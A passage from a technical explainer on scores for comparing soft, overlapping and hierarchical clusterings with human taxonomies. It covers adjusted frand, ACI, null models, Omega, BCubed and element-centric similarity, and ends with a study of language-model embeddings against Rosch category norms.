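They define their index, frand, through four soft pair counts. A pair with bond u in one partition and v in the other adds min(u, v) to the count of pairs together in both, and min(1 − u, 1 − v) to the count of pairs apart in both. For memberships that sum to one, these two numbers add up to 1 − |u − v|, so frand is 1 minus the average absolute difference in bonds. A partition can therefore agree fully with itself even when its bonds come from multiplying memberships, because the second step no longer multiplies one partition's bonds by the other's.

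In people's memberships, apple and orange have a bond of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In the model's, the bond is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, a difference of 0.24. The average difference over all 15 pairs is 0.168, which gives a frand of 0.832. The average over all pairs of pairs gives a chance level of 0.773, so the adjusted frand index is (0.832 − 0.773)/(1 − 0.773) = 0.26. Horta and Campello prove that the adjusted frand index equals ARI for hard partitions. ACI with the exact chance level also equals ARI for hard partitions.

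The next table repeats the comparisons from the discussion of sARI with the two new scores.

| Comparison | ARI after hardening | sARI | ACI | Adjusted frand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people with themselves | 1 | −0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| people with model | 1 | −0.12 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| people with hard taxonomy | 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| model with hard taxonomy | 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Nothing now scores higher against the human taxonomy than the taxonomy itself does. The last two rows are still equal because, like sARI, neither score can detect a reversal of typicality when the reference is hard.

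### Why the two scores differ

The concordance bond also equals the sum, over all clusters, of the smaller of the two items' memberships. If memberships are probabilities, this sum is the highest possible probability that the two items share a cluster, given those memberships. The frand bond is the probability that they share a cluster if their cluster assignments are independent. The two bonds are equal when at least one item belongs fully to a single cluster, and they can differ greatly when both items are borderline.

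Apple and carrot have fruit memberships of 0.6 and 0.4 in the model, which give a concordance bond of 0.8 and a frand bond of 0.48. People separate the two foods clearly, with a concordance bond of 0.2 and a frand bond of 0.18. The pair therefore counts as a disagreement of 0.6 in the concordance score and 0.3 in frand, which is why ACI is lower for the six foods.

The order of the two scores can reverse on a longer list. With 600 foods, a hundred for each row of the original table, ACI rises to 0.39 and the adjusted frand index only to 0.29. The longer list contains many pairs of foods with identical memberships. Two foods with the same memberships as apple have a concordance bond of 1 for both people and the model, so the pair counts as full agreement. Their frand bond is 0.82 for people but 0.52 for the model, because apple is more borderline in the model.

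Which bond is more accurate depends on the individual answers that were averaged to get the memberships. If half of all people count both roller skates and skateboards as vehicles and the other half count neither, the concordance bond of 1 is correct and the frand bond of 0.5 is too low. The frand bond is more accurate for billiards and hiking. Their averages of 0.6 came from two equal groups, one that accepted billiards at 80 percent and hiking at 40 percent, and one with the reverse rates. Assuming that answers are independent within each group, a person gives the two activities the same answer with a probability of 0.44. The frand bond of 0.52 is fairly close to this, while the concordance bond is again 1.

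A researcher who has each person's answers can avoid both assumptions on the human side by using the share of people who gave two items the same answer as the bond between those items. The difference form works equally well with these bonds. The network's bonds must still be computed with one of the two formulas, unless the memberships come from repeated clusterings in which the researcher can count how often two items share a cluster.

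### What a perfect score implies

Identical partitions always score 1, but different partitions sometimes do too. Suppose three foods have fruit memberships of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 in one partition and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in the other. Every fruit membership is 0.2 higher in the second partition, so the differences between foods are the same, and the concordance and ACI are both 1. After hardening, the first partition has two fruits and a vegetable and the second has three fruits, so ARI is 0. The adjusted frand index is also 0, because its bonds depend on the memberships themselves and not only on the differences between them.

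Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that a perfect concordance guarantees identical partitions, apart from cluster names, if each item's memberships sum to one and each cluster in both partitions has at least one full member. The bond between an item and a full member of a cluster equals the item's membership in that cluster, so if all the bonds match, the memberships must match too. The same conditions are enough for frand, because its bond between an item and a full member has the same value.

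Without full members, frand can also miss differences. Suppose there are three clusters, and two items have memberships of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, 0.2, 0.3. Replacing every membership m by ⅔ − m gives about 0.17, 0.37, 0.47 and 0.17, 0.47, 0.37. The memberships still sum to one, and both formulas give the same bond between the items as before. But the two items had the same strongest cluster at first and now have different ones.

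Soft clusters from a network often have no full members. Fuzzy c-means, for example, gives an item a membership of exactly 1 only if the item lies on a cluster centre, and a softmax over distances never gives exactly 1. Exact ties in all bonds are unlikely in real data, but near-ties are possible, so a high ACI alone doesn't rule out a shift in the boundary. In the three-food example, computing ARI as well would reveal the shift.

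### Softness counts as disagreement too

Both scores compare the size of the bonds, so they depend on overall softness as well as on which items are central. Raising the temperature from 1 to 4, as in the earlier example, softens people's own memberships without changing the order of the foods, but ACI falls from 1 to 0.12 and the adjusted frand index to 0.10. The model that reverses typicality scores higher on both, at 0.19 and 0.26.

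A more extreme case is the earlier model that gives every fruit 0.51 and every vegetable 0.49. Its ACI against people is only 0.01.

Unlike the low scores sARI gives when comparing a set of memberships with itself, these values reflect real differences between the two sets, even if those differences come only from the analyst's choice of temperature.

### Null models for hard partitions

So far, chance has meant shuffling the items. Gates and Ahn examine two alternatives in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*. One makes every clustering with the given number of clusters equally likely, whatever the cluster sizes, and the other makes every clustering of the items equally likely, with any number of clusters.

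For hard partitions, all three models fit one formula. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that a random pair is together in the first and second clustering, then

expected Rand = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

and only the value of q changes.

| Null model | What it keeps fixed | Probability q that a pair is together |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled items | number and sizes of clusters | the observed share of pairs together |
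| Fixed number | number of clusters, K | about 1/K |
| All clusterings | number of items, n | roughly (log n)/n |

The human taxonomy is given, so it makes little sense to replace it with a random one. Gates and Ahn recommend a one-sided comparison in this case, which randomises only the network's clustering and uses the taxonomy's own share of pairs for q₂. If the randomisation shuffles items, one-sided and two-sided comparisons give the same result.

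The shuffling and fixed-number models differ most when clusters are uneven. Suppose a network puts 91 of 100 words in one cluster and gives each of the other nine its own cluster, while people have ten categories of ten. If the two groupings are unrelated, the Rand index is about 0.23. Shuffling preserves the giant cluster, so this is exactly the chance level and the adjusted score is 0. Under the one-sided fixed-number model, which allows ten clusters of any size, the expected index is about 0.83 because most random clusterings are far more even. The adjusted score is then about −3.4. The shuffling score measures whether the right words are in the giant cluster, while the fixed-number score also penalises the network for having such a cluster.

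Gates and Ahn found that the choice of null model can also strongly affect how comparisons between clusterings rank. They made all six pairwise comparisons among four clusterings of 20 items: one with four equal clusters, one that differed from it by a single item, one with ten pairs, and one with ten clusters of uneven size. When the null model treated all clusterings as equally likely, every comparison had the same chance level, so the order matched that of the raw Rand index. That chance level was about 0.80. The uneven clustering had a raw score of only about 0.76 against each of the others, so its adjusted scores were all negative.

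One test on real data used 400 runs of k-means on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, always with ten clusters. Nearly every run produced different cluster sizes. Ordinary ARI was consistently higher than the one-sided fixed-number version. Switching between the two scores changed which run ranked closest to the true digits, and it changed the rank of most other runs too.

The choice of chance model can even change whether a method appears to beat chance. Gates and Ahn clustered tissue samples from 35 studies of gene activity in cancer and compared the clusters with the known groups. In seven studies, ordinary ARI was positive but the one-sided fixed-number score was negative. In three, the signs were reversed. Some of the seven had an ordinary ARI above 0.4, which few readers would suspect of being worse than chance.

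### Null models for soft partitions

ACI and the adjusted frand index both shuffle whole membership lists among the items, so every random partition contains exactly the same lists as the original. DeWolfe and Andrews object that this is too restrictive, because no clustering method fixes the set of lists before assigning them to items, and the shuffled partitions leave out many that the method could have produced.

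They propose drawing each item's memberships independently from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of positive numbers that sum to one. Its density for memberships x₁ to x_K is proportional to

x₁^(α₁ − 1) × x₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × x_K^(α_K − 1)

Small values of α make most memberships close to 0 or 1, and large values make them more even. If one α is larger than the others, its cluster tends to be larger. DeWolfe and Andrews use the distribution in three ways:

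- the fitted model estimates a separate α for each cluster from the observed memberships
- the symmetric model estimates one α that all clusters share, so random clusters have equal expected sizes
- the flat model sets every α to 1, which makes all possible membership lists equally likely

Because the items are independent, the expected concordance of a whole partition equals that of a single random pair. DeWolfe and Andrews estimate this value by drawing many random pairs. In their checks, more than 99.5 percent of the resulting scores were within 0.01 of the long-run average.

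The flat model has an exact solution for two clusters. If both partitions are random, the expected concordance is 11/15, or 0.733. If people's memberships for the six foods stay fixed, it is 0.697.

| Null model for the foods | Chance level | ACI |
|---|---|---|
| shuffled items | 0.705 | 0.19 |
| flat, both partitions random | 0.733 | 0.10 |
| flat, people's memberships fixed | 0.697 | 0.21 |

The raw concordance is 0.76 in every row. A reader who saw only an adjusted score of 0.10 or 0.21 might think that one model was twice as good as another. (The fitted and symmetric models coincide here, since the two clusters mirror each other. Their α is about 0.9, so they are close to the flat model.)

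DeWolfe and Andrews found larger effects in a small example with nine points and three clusters. One nearly hard partition had clusters of seven, one and one points, and another had three clusters of three. With shuffling, the ACI between these two partitions was about 0.1, and the pair ranked third of ten comparisons. With the three Dirichlet models, the ACI was between −0.3 and −1, and the pair ranked last under the fitted and symmetric models. The same two pairs were the most similar under every model, and each consisted of a nearly hard partition and its hardened version.

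They also ran a large simulation in which both partitions were random, varying the number of points, the number and sizes of the clusters, and the softness. The average scores for the fitted model and for shuffling never differed by more than 0.07, while the symmetric and flat models followed different trends. With more clusters, for example, the average score rose under the flat model and fell under the symmetric one. So replacing shuffling with the fitted model will often change the average score only slightly, despite the reversals in the small example.

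An adjusted score should average zero when the null model is true, but Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026) show in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* that it does not always do so. They prove that the average is zero if the expected value and the maximum used in the correction are the same for every random clustering that the null model can produce. Shuffling meets this condition because every shuffled clustering has the same cluster sizes as the data. The fixed-number and all-clusterings models also meet it because they ignore the observed sizes.

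The guarantee no longer holds when a null model estimates a quantity from the data and then lets it vary. Lippitt and colleagues construct an artificial index, the squared number of items with a given label, and a null model that draws labels at random in the observed proportions. With two items, one of which has the label, the index is 1, its expected value is 1.5 and its maximum is 4, so the adjusted index is (1 − 1.5)/(4 − 1.5) = −0.2. The adjusted index is 0 if neither or both items have the label, so its average is below zero.

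They leave soft partitions to future work, but their reasoning applies to them too. Shuffling complete membership lists keeps the expected value constant, so ACI and the adjusted frand index average zero under their own null model. The same is true of the flat model, because it uses only the number of clusters. The fitted and symmetric models estimate α from the data, so a random partition drawn from them would give a slightly different α and therefore a different chance level. Their average may still be very close to zero, particularly for long lists, but a researcher should check this by simulation.

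### Choosing a score and a null model

Comparing one of the study's own partitions with itself is a worthwhile test before using any software for soft scores. It takes a minute and would rule out sARI and the original Campello, Brouwer and Anderson indices for comparing two soft partitions.

The choice between ACI and the adjusted frand index should depend on what the memberships mean. ACI suits memberships that express position relative to a shared boundary, so that two items with equal values are alike. The adjusted frand index suits probabilities that are roughly independent from item to item. It also has an extension, the grand index, for memberships that don't sum to one. If neither interpretation is clearly right, computing both takes little effort, and a ranking of networks that changes between them is too unreliable to report as a finding.

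Gates and Ahn advise choosing the null model based on what the clustering method fixes. K-means fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes, so a fixed-number model suits its hard clusters, with the human taxonomy held constant. The flat model serves a similar purpose for soft memberships, although it also assumes that every degree of softness is equally plausible. Shuffling is better if the question is only whether the right items are in each cluster, given the network's cluster sizes and softness.

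The choice of null model matters most when a researcher compares several networks. If people's memberships and the number of clusters are held fixed, the flat model gives every network the same chance level, so the adjusted scores rank the networks in the same order as the raw concordance. Shuffling gives each network its own chance level, which depends on how soft its memberships are, and this can change the ranking. A researcher should therefore choose the null model before seeing the scores, and report the raw concordance and chance level with the adjusted score (0.76, 0.705 and 0.19 for the foods) so that readers can recalculate it with another baseline.

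## Scores for overlapping groups and hierarchies

A word can strongly activate several SAE features at once, or none above the cut-off, and its activations can add up to any total. ACI and the adjusted frand index assume that each item's memberships sum to one. To use them on SAE features, a researcher first has to divide each item's activations by their total.

As with the tomato and the mushroom, the division makes full membership in two groups look the same as half membership in each. It can also make items look less alike than they are. Two tools that belonged to exactly the same six categories as the chainsaw would have a frand bond of only 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6.

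### A duck in two groups

Suppose a network forms the groups {robin, eagle, duck} and {duck, trout, shark}, while the taxonomy has the birds {robin, eagle, duck} and the fish {trout, shark}. The only difference is that the network also puts the duck with the fish. The network's second group might be "animals found in water", in which case the duck belongs there.

Hardening gives an ARI of 1 if the duck's strongest group is the one with the birds, and 0.17 if it is the one with the fish. If the researcher instead divides the duck's memberships by their total, the adjusted frand index is 0.58, the same as for an animal that really was half bird and half fish.

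Several scores accept overlapping groups directly. They give this example anything from 0.41 to 0.87, because they count different things as agreement.

### Omega

Linda Collins and Clyde Dent extended ARI to overlapping groups in 1988. *Overlapping Community Detection in Networks* (2011) lists their Omega index as one of the two most widely used scores for such groups, along with a version of mutual information. Omega counts how many groups each pair of items shares. Two clusterings agree on a pair if this number is the same in both:

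Omega = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the sum, over every possible number of shared groups, of the proportion of pairs with that number in one clustering multiplied by the proportion in the other. Correcting for it matters because a random pair will probably share no groups even when most items belong to many groups, as McDaid, Greene and Hurley (2011) note in *Normalized Mutual Information to evaluate overlapping community finding algorithms*.

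In the duck example, 6 of the 10 pairs share one group in the network and 4 share none. In the taxonomy, 4 pairs share one group and 6 share none. The two groupings differ only on duck–trout and duck–shark, so the observed agreement is 0.8. The expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so Omega is (0.8 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48) = 0.62. Omega equals ARI when both groupings are hard partitions.

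Omega gives no partial credit. Suppose the network reproduces the taxonomy, except that two of its features respond to the same three birds. Each pair of birds then shares two groups in the network but only one in the taxonomy, so Omega counts all three pairs as disagreements. The raw agreement is 7 out of 10, the same as if the network had no bird group. Omega falls to 0.50, lower than for the misplaced duck. DeWolfe, Prałat and Théberge (2026), in *A Pragmatic Method for Comparing Clusterings with Overlaps and Outliers*, call this harsh.

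The problem is serious for SAEs. Two fruits might share a dozen active features but only one human category, so Omega would count the pair as a mismatch however well the features describe fruit. Omega works better after the analyst has merged related features into a small number of groups.

### Extended BCubed

BCubed began as a way to score groups of words that refer to the same person or thing. Its extended version gives partial credit when two items share different numbers of groups. For items i and j, let g be the number of network groups they share and c the number of human categories. Then

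- precision averages min(g, c)/g over all items j that share a network group with i
- recall averages min(g, c)/c over all items j that share a category with i

Both include the comparison of i with itself and are then averaged over all items. Low precision means that the network puts items together more often than people do, and low recall means that it misses some of the human groupings.

The duck shares a network group with all five animals, including itself. Robin and eagle each count 1, trout and shark each count 0, and the duck counts ½ because it is in two network groups but only one human category. Its precision is therefore 2.5/5 = 0.5. Trout and shark each have a precision of 2/3, robin and eagle each have 1, and the average is 0.77. Recall is 1 because every pair of animals that shares a human category also shares a network group. The usual formula for combining them, 2 × precision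 × recall / (precision + recall), gives 0.87.

For the duplicated bird feature, precision is 0.70, recall is 1 and the combined score is 0.82, which seems fairer than Omega's 0.50. The lower precision correctly shows that the network has too many groups, and the perfect recall correctly shows that it misses nothing.

Extended BCubed has no correction for chance. It also compares each item with itself, which guarantees some credit, so even very poor groupings score above zero. An item in no network group shares no group with any item, including itself, so its precision is undefined.

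### Overlapping mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one clustering reduces uncertainty about another. In 2009 Andrea Lancichinetti and colleagues adapted it to overlapping groups by treating each group as a yes-or-no question about a random item. A group that contains a proportion p of the items has an uncertainty, or entropy, of

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

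For each group in either clustering, the method finds the group in the other clustering that leaves the least uncertainty about it. It divides that uncertainty by the first group's entropy, H, averages the results within each clustering, and subtracts the mean of the two averages from 1.

Membership in the network's group {duck, trout, shark} has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Once we know which animals are in the taxonomy's fish category, 0.55 bits remain, or 57 percent of the original entropy. The network's bird group matches the taxonomy's exactly, so no entropy remains for it. The average remaining share for the two groups is 28 percent. It is also 28 percent when we use the network's groups to predict the taxonomy's categories, so the score is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

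The duck example also shows why the method needs a rule against matching a group to its complement. The taxonomy's {trout, shark} contains exactly the animals missing from the network's {robin, eagle, duck}, so each group completely determines the other, and without the rule the method would count them as a perfect match.

McDaid and colleagues object to how the method scales its result. Suppose a taxonomy has 20 categories of 10 items each, and a network finds just one of them. That group has a perfect match, so one of the two directions contributes its full half of the score. The total is just over 0.5, although the network missed 19 categories. The reverse case is more worrying for large SAEs. If every possible combination of items were a group, every human category would have a perfect match, and the score would again be slightly above 0.5.

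McDaid and colleagues propose dividing the mutual information by the larger of the two clusterings' total entropies, which gives a more intuitive score of 1/20 = 0.05 for the network with one category. Dividing by the average of the two entropies would instead give 0.10, by their geometric mean 0.22, and by the smaller one 1. DeWolfe and colleagues therefore regard the choice of denominator as an assumption that needs justification, much like a null model. In the duck example, the original scaling and McDaid and colleagues' version both give 0.72.

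*Community detection algorithms* (2009) acknowledges that overlapping mutual information gives values close but not identical to those of ordinary mutual information when no groups overlap. The overlapping version can also be insensitive to weak agreement. In *On comparing clusterings*, Gates, Wood and colleagues (2017) divided 1,024 items into 32 equal groups and compared this clustering with partly shuffled copies. The score reached zero once they had shuffled just over half of the items, so it couldn't distinguish a poor match from no match.

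### The adjusted grand index

All the scores described so far need a cut-off that turns activations into all-or-nothing memberships. Horta and Campello designed the grand index to accept graded memberships, which can add up to any total.

For each pair of items, the index computes three quantities in each clustering:

- together: the sum over groups of the two items' memberships multiplied together
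- total: the sum of one item's memberships multiplied by the sum of the other's
- apart: total minus together

With all-or-nothing memberships, "together" is the number of groups that the two items share. "Apart" counts the ways of choosing one group for each item so that the groups differ. For every pair, the index takes the smaller of the two "together" values and the smaller of the two "apart" values, and adds them up over all pairs:

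grand index = (sum of smaller "together" values + sum of smaller "apart" values) / (larger of the two sums of totals)

In the network, the duck's memberships sum to 2, so each of the four pairs that include it has a total of 2. The other six pairs have a total of 1, which makes 14 for the network, against 10 for the taxonomy. The smaller "together" values sum to 4 and the smaller "apart" values to 6, so the grand index is 10/14 = 0.71. Shuffling the animals would give 0.51 on average, and the adjusted grand index is

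(0.714 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.41

This differs from the 0.58 for a duck that is half in each group, so the index keeps a distinction that is lost when memberships are divided. But an extra membership counts against every pair that includes the item. The duck's second group doubles the total for the robin and duck pair in the network, even though the two share the bird group in both clusterings.

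The denominator handles unequal totals. If a network had the same groups as the taxonomy but all its memberships were half as large, the frand index would still be 1. For the five animals, the grand index would be 0.25 and its adjusted version 0.14. This drop is reasonable if a membership of 0.5 means the same thing in the network and the taxonomy. SAE activations don't share a unit with taxonomy memberships, so the drop could come entirely from their scale. An analyst should put each feature on a common scale before using the grand index, for example by dividing its activations by their maximum.

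Horta and Campello compared the grand index and its adjusted version with 32 other scores. They tested the scores on overlapping groups, using generated points that formed four clusters in a plane. The points formed two clusters along each axis alone, so the correct answer had eight overlapping groups: four in the plane and two along each axis. They ran a clustering algorithm with many distance settings, some of which found exactly these groups. Both versions of the grand index reached their maximum of 1 for the correct answer, as did eight of the other scores, including extended BCubed and the concordance of Hüllermeier and colleagues.

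They then compared random overlapping clusterings, placing each item in a random number of groups. None of the eight existing scores kept a constant average as the number of groups changed. One of them, the 2011 version of Anderson's index, produced minus infinity because it divided by a number close to zero.

Only the adjusted grand index passed both tests for every type of clustering tested, from hard partitions to graded memberships that can sum to any total. An index by Brouwer also had a stable average near zero throughout, but it gave the correct answer a score of 1 only for hard partitions. The random clusterings didn't follow the shuffling model behind the adjusted grand index, so its formula didn't guarantee its success. The 32 scores did not include Omega or overlapping mutual information.

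### Element-centric similarity

Gates and colleagues compare clusterings one item at a time, using a random walk. For robin, the walk starts at robin, picks one of robin's groups at random, and moves to a random member of that group, possibly robin again. It continues this way from each new item, but before every step it has a 10 percent chance of returning to robin. Robin's profile is the proportion of time the walk spends at each item in the long run.

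Write A_ik for the membership of item i in group k. The probability of moving from item i to item j is then

w_ij = sum over groups k of (A_ik / sum of i's memberships) × (A_jk / sum of k's memberships)

If p and q are an item's profiles in the two clusterings, its similarity is

1 − (sum of |p − q| over all items) / (2 × 0.9)

The final score is the average over all items. The factor of 0.9 is needed because both walks keep returning to the same starting item, so their profiles can never be completely different.

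In the taxonomy, a walk starting at robin stays among the birds, spending 40 percent of its time at robin and 30 percent each at eagle and duck. In the network, it can reach the fish through duck and spends about 11 percent of its time at each of trout and shark. The similarity is 0.75 for robin and eagle, 0.67 for duck, and 0.42 for trout and shark, with an average of 0.60.

The item scores help to show where two clusterings differ, but an item can score low even when its own memberships are the same in both. Trout and shark have the lowest scores, although only the duck has an extra membership, because adding the duck to their group of two lowers their scores more than the duck's.

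Two unrelated clusterings with the same group sizes score above zero, which Gates and colleagues consider an advantage because the sizes do match. Matching sizes matter little when comparing concepts, so a researcher should also report the average score after shuffling the items.

In a practical test, they sorted brain regions by activity into overlapping, hierarchical groups for 48 people, 19 of whom had schizophrenia. A classifier that used the element-centric similarities between people's groupings identified who had schizophrenia with an average accuracy of 84 percent, compared with 75 to 80 percent in earlier work. It was less accurate when it used only one level of the hierarchy, which suggests that reducing the groups to one level loses useful information, though the sample was small.

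### Matching a flat clustering to levels of a taxonomy

A taxonomy with several levels is also an overlapping clustering, since an apple belongs to both "apple or pear" and "fruit". But most of the scores above would penalise a network with flat clusters for lacking some of the levels.

If the earlier taxonomy of eight foods includes both its two large groups (fruit and vegetables) and the four pairs within them (such as apple and pear), a network with only the two large groups has an Omega of 0.74. A network with only the four pairs has an Omega of 0.09, although neither network puts any food in the wrong group. The second score is so low because apple and pear share two categories in the taxonomy but only one group in the network.

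Element-centric similarity can instead focus on one level at a time. Each group in the taxonomy gets a level l, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom, and an item's membership in that group gets the weight

e^(r × l)

where the analyst chooses r. A negative r emphasises the broad groups at the top and a large positive r the narrow ones at the bottom. For the eight foods, fruit and vegetables have a weight of 1 and the pairs have a weight of e^r. The flat network needs no weights.

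| r | Network with two large groups | Network with four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each network scores close to 1 at some value of r, and that value shows which level it matches. A network that has the two large groups but puts the carrot with the fruits scores no higher than about 0.71 at any r. Measured against the fruit and vegetable groups, that network had a higher ARI than the one with four pairs. Varying r therefore helps distinguish a difference in level from a conflict over which items go together.

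Gates and colleagues show the same effect on a hierarchy with more levels, and describe r as a "zooming lens". They used r = 8 in their brain study, but warn that the value at which the lowest level dominates depends on the height of the hierarchy. Plotting the score over many values of r is more informative than reporting it at one value, particularly if the analyst picked that value after seeing the results.

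### Best matches and items in no group

DeWolfe and colleagues take a simpler approach, which is to find the closest match for each group. They measure the match between groups A and B by the Jaccard index (items in both, divided by items in at least one). The score in one direction is the average best match, with each group weighted by its size:

one-way score = sum over groups A of |A| × (best Jaccard index for A) / sum over groups A of |A|

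The full score is the mean of the one-way scores in the two directions. In the duck example, the bird groups match perfectly, and {duck, trout, shark} matches {trout, shark} with a Jaccard index of 2/3. The one-way score is (3 × 1 + 3 × 2/3)/6 = 0.83 from the network to the taxonomy and (3 × 1 + 2 × 2/3)/5 = 0.87 in the other direction, so the full score is 0.85.

The score of 0.85 overstates the agreement because it isn't corrected for chance. Shuffling the five animals gives 0.58 on average. With the usual adjustment, 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.64, close to Omega's 0.62. On a long list, two unrelated divisions into halves would score about 0.33 before adjustment.

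The one-way scores are useful for SAEs because a dictionary may have thousands of features with no counterpart in a taxonomy of animals, such as features for punctuation. Scoring only from the taxonomy to the network measures whether each human category has a matching feature and ignores the other features. But with thousands of candidates, some features will match a small category by luck, so a shuffled baseline is essential here too.

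For items in no group, which DeWolfe and colleagues call outliers, they add a separate term. Let O₁ and O₂ be the sets of items that the two clusterings leave out. The one-way score becomes

(share of items in O₁) × Jaccard(O₁, O₂) + (share of items not in O₁) × one-way score

Suppose we add a snail and a crab to the five animals. The taxonomy of birds and fish leaves out both, while the network leaves out only the snail and groups the crab with the duck, trout and shark. The two sets of outliers have a Jaccard index of 1/2, and the network's water group now matches the fish category with an index of only 2/4. The scores in the two directions are 0.68 and 0.71, and the full score is 0.70.

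This treatment distinguishes an item in no group from an item that forms its own group. The natural extension of element-centric similarity would treat the two alike. Horta and Campello's definitions require every item to have some membership, so the grand index doesn't properly cover outliers either.

The outlier term can dominate the score when most items are in no group. If 90 of 100 words activate none of the features and fall outside the taxonomy, the score is at least 0.90, even if the features and the taxonomy group the other ten words completely differently. The score for the groups is therefore worth reporting separately.

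DeWolfe and colleagues tested the score on artificial clusterings in which they gradually expanded or shrank the groups. In one experiment, items in the reference clustering belonged to three groups on average. In another, some items belonged to no group. In both, the score was highest at the reference and fell as the clusterings became more different from it. Element-centric similarity did the same, but it stayed rather high for heavily overlapping groups.

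A common criticism of best-match scores is that they ignore what happens to the unmatched part of a group. If a network splits off half of the birds, the best match for the bird category is the same whether the other half stays together or is scattered over several groups. DeWolfe and colleagues reply that these two cases need not count as different amounts of disagreement. The distinction can matter for concepts, because a split into songbirds and waterfowl makes more sense than a random scattering. Inspecting the groups would reveal the difference.

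One minus the score also doesn't behave like an ordinary distance. DeWolfe and colleagues give three clusterings of three items in which two of the clusterings are 0.39 apart directly, but the distances through the third add up to only 0.32. So, unlike with concordance, knowing that two networks each match people well doesn't let us infer how well they match each other.

### Different groups with a perfect score

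Scores based on pairs can miss a disagreement about whole groups. Consider six items, A to F, and two clusterings:

- {A, B, C}, {A, E, F}, {B, D, F}, {C, D, E}
- {D, E, F}, {B, C, D}, {A, C, E}, {A, B, F}

The two clusterings have no groups in common. Yet each clustering puts every item in two groups, and each pair of items shares the same number of groups in both: none for A–D, B–E and C–F, and one for all other pairs. Omega, extended BCubed and the adjusted grand index therefore all give a perfect score of 1.

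Element-centric similarity also gives 1. All the groups have three members, so the walks have the same probabilities at every step. The best-match score is only 0.50, because each group shares at most two items with any group in the other clustering.

| Score | Duck in two groups | Six items, no group in common |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | 0.62 | 1 |
| Extended BCubed | 0.87 | 1 |
| Overlapping mutual information | 0.72 | 0.08 |
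| Adjusted grand index | 0.41 | 1 |
| Element-centric similarity | 0.60 | 1 |
| Best match | 0.85 | 0.50 |

DeWolfe and colleagues make a similar objection to element-centric similarity with a different example. They compare a single group containing all items with a clustering of equal-sized groups in which every pair of items appears together in the same number of groups, and state that the score is 1. With three animals, the comparison is between the single group {robin, eagle, duck} and the three groups {robin, eagle}, {eagle, duck} and {robin, duck}. But the formula by Gates and colleagues gives 0.98 here, because it includes steps where the walk stays at the same item, and these are more likely in a group of two than in a group of three. Removing those steps would give exactly 1. The six-item example scores 1 with or without them.

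Real features are unlikely to have such exact symmetry. Still, a pair-based score can be high when few groups match, so reporting a best-match score as well is sensible.

### Choosing a score

The table assumes n items and K₁ and K₂ groups. The costs describe how the work grows, not actual running times.

| Data | Suitable score | Main caution | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few overlapping groups, where the exact number shared matters | Omega | no partial credit | every pair of items, about n² |
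| Overlapping groups, where extra and missing groupings need separate scores | Extended BCubed | no chance correction | about n² |
| Overlapping groups, where each should predict a group on the other side | Overlapping mutual information, divided by the larger entropy | can be zero for weak matches | every pair of groups, at most about n × K₁ × K₂ |
| Graded memberships with any total | Adjusted grand index | needs a common scale | about n² × (K₁ + K₂ + log n) |
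| Taxonomy with several levels | Element-centric similarity over a range of r | no chance correction | up to n⁴, but low for hard partitions |
| Overlapping groups, with some items in none | Best match with the outlier term | no chance correction | every pair of groups, less if most memberships are zero |

Gates and colleagues give a running time of n⁴ for element-centric similarity because they count a separate matrix inversion for each item. But the matrix of step probabilities is the same for every starting item, so one inversion gives all the profiles and reduces the running time to about n³. That is practical for the 1,854 concepts in THINGS, but not for millions of tokens.

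## What studies comparing models with human categories have found

Shani and colleagues tested more than 40 language models against three classic sets of category norms. The sets contain 1,049 words in total: 48 from Rosch (1973), 552 from Rosch (1975), and 449 from McCloskey and Glucksberg.

They took two kinds of embedding from each model. Static embeddings are the vectors a model stores for words or pieces of words before it processes any text. Contextual embeddings come from the model's inner layers after it has read a short sentence such as "This is a robin." When a model split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors. They then used k-means to assign each word to exactly one cluster.

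Their main result uses adjusted mutual information (AMI), which, like ARI, is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. BERT is an encoder, a model that reads the text on both sides of a word. Most of the other models are decoders, which predict the next word from the preceding ones.

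### ARI values near zero

The ARI values are far lower. The table shows some of the values Shani and colleagues list for static embeddings. The last column gives each model's typicality correlation on the 1975 words.

| Model | ARI, Rosch 1973 | ARI, Rosch 1975 | ARI, McCloskey and Glucksberg | Typicality correlation, Rosch 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
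| RoBERTa-large | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| T5-large | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

If both groupings of the 1975 words had ten clusters of about equal size, two words chosen at random would share a human category about 10 percent of the time. With an ARI of 0.22, two words that BERT groups together would share a human category about 30 percent of the time. For Qwen1.5-32B, the figure would be no better than the 10 percent expected by chance.

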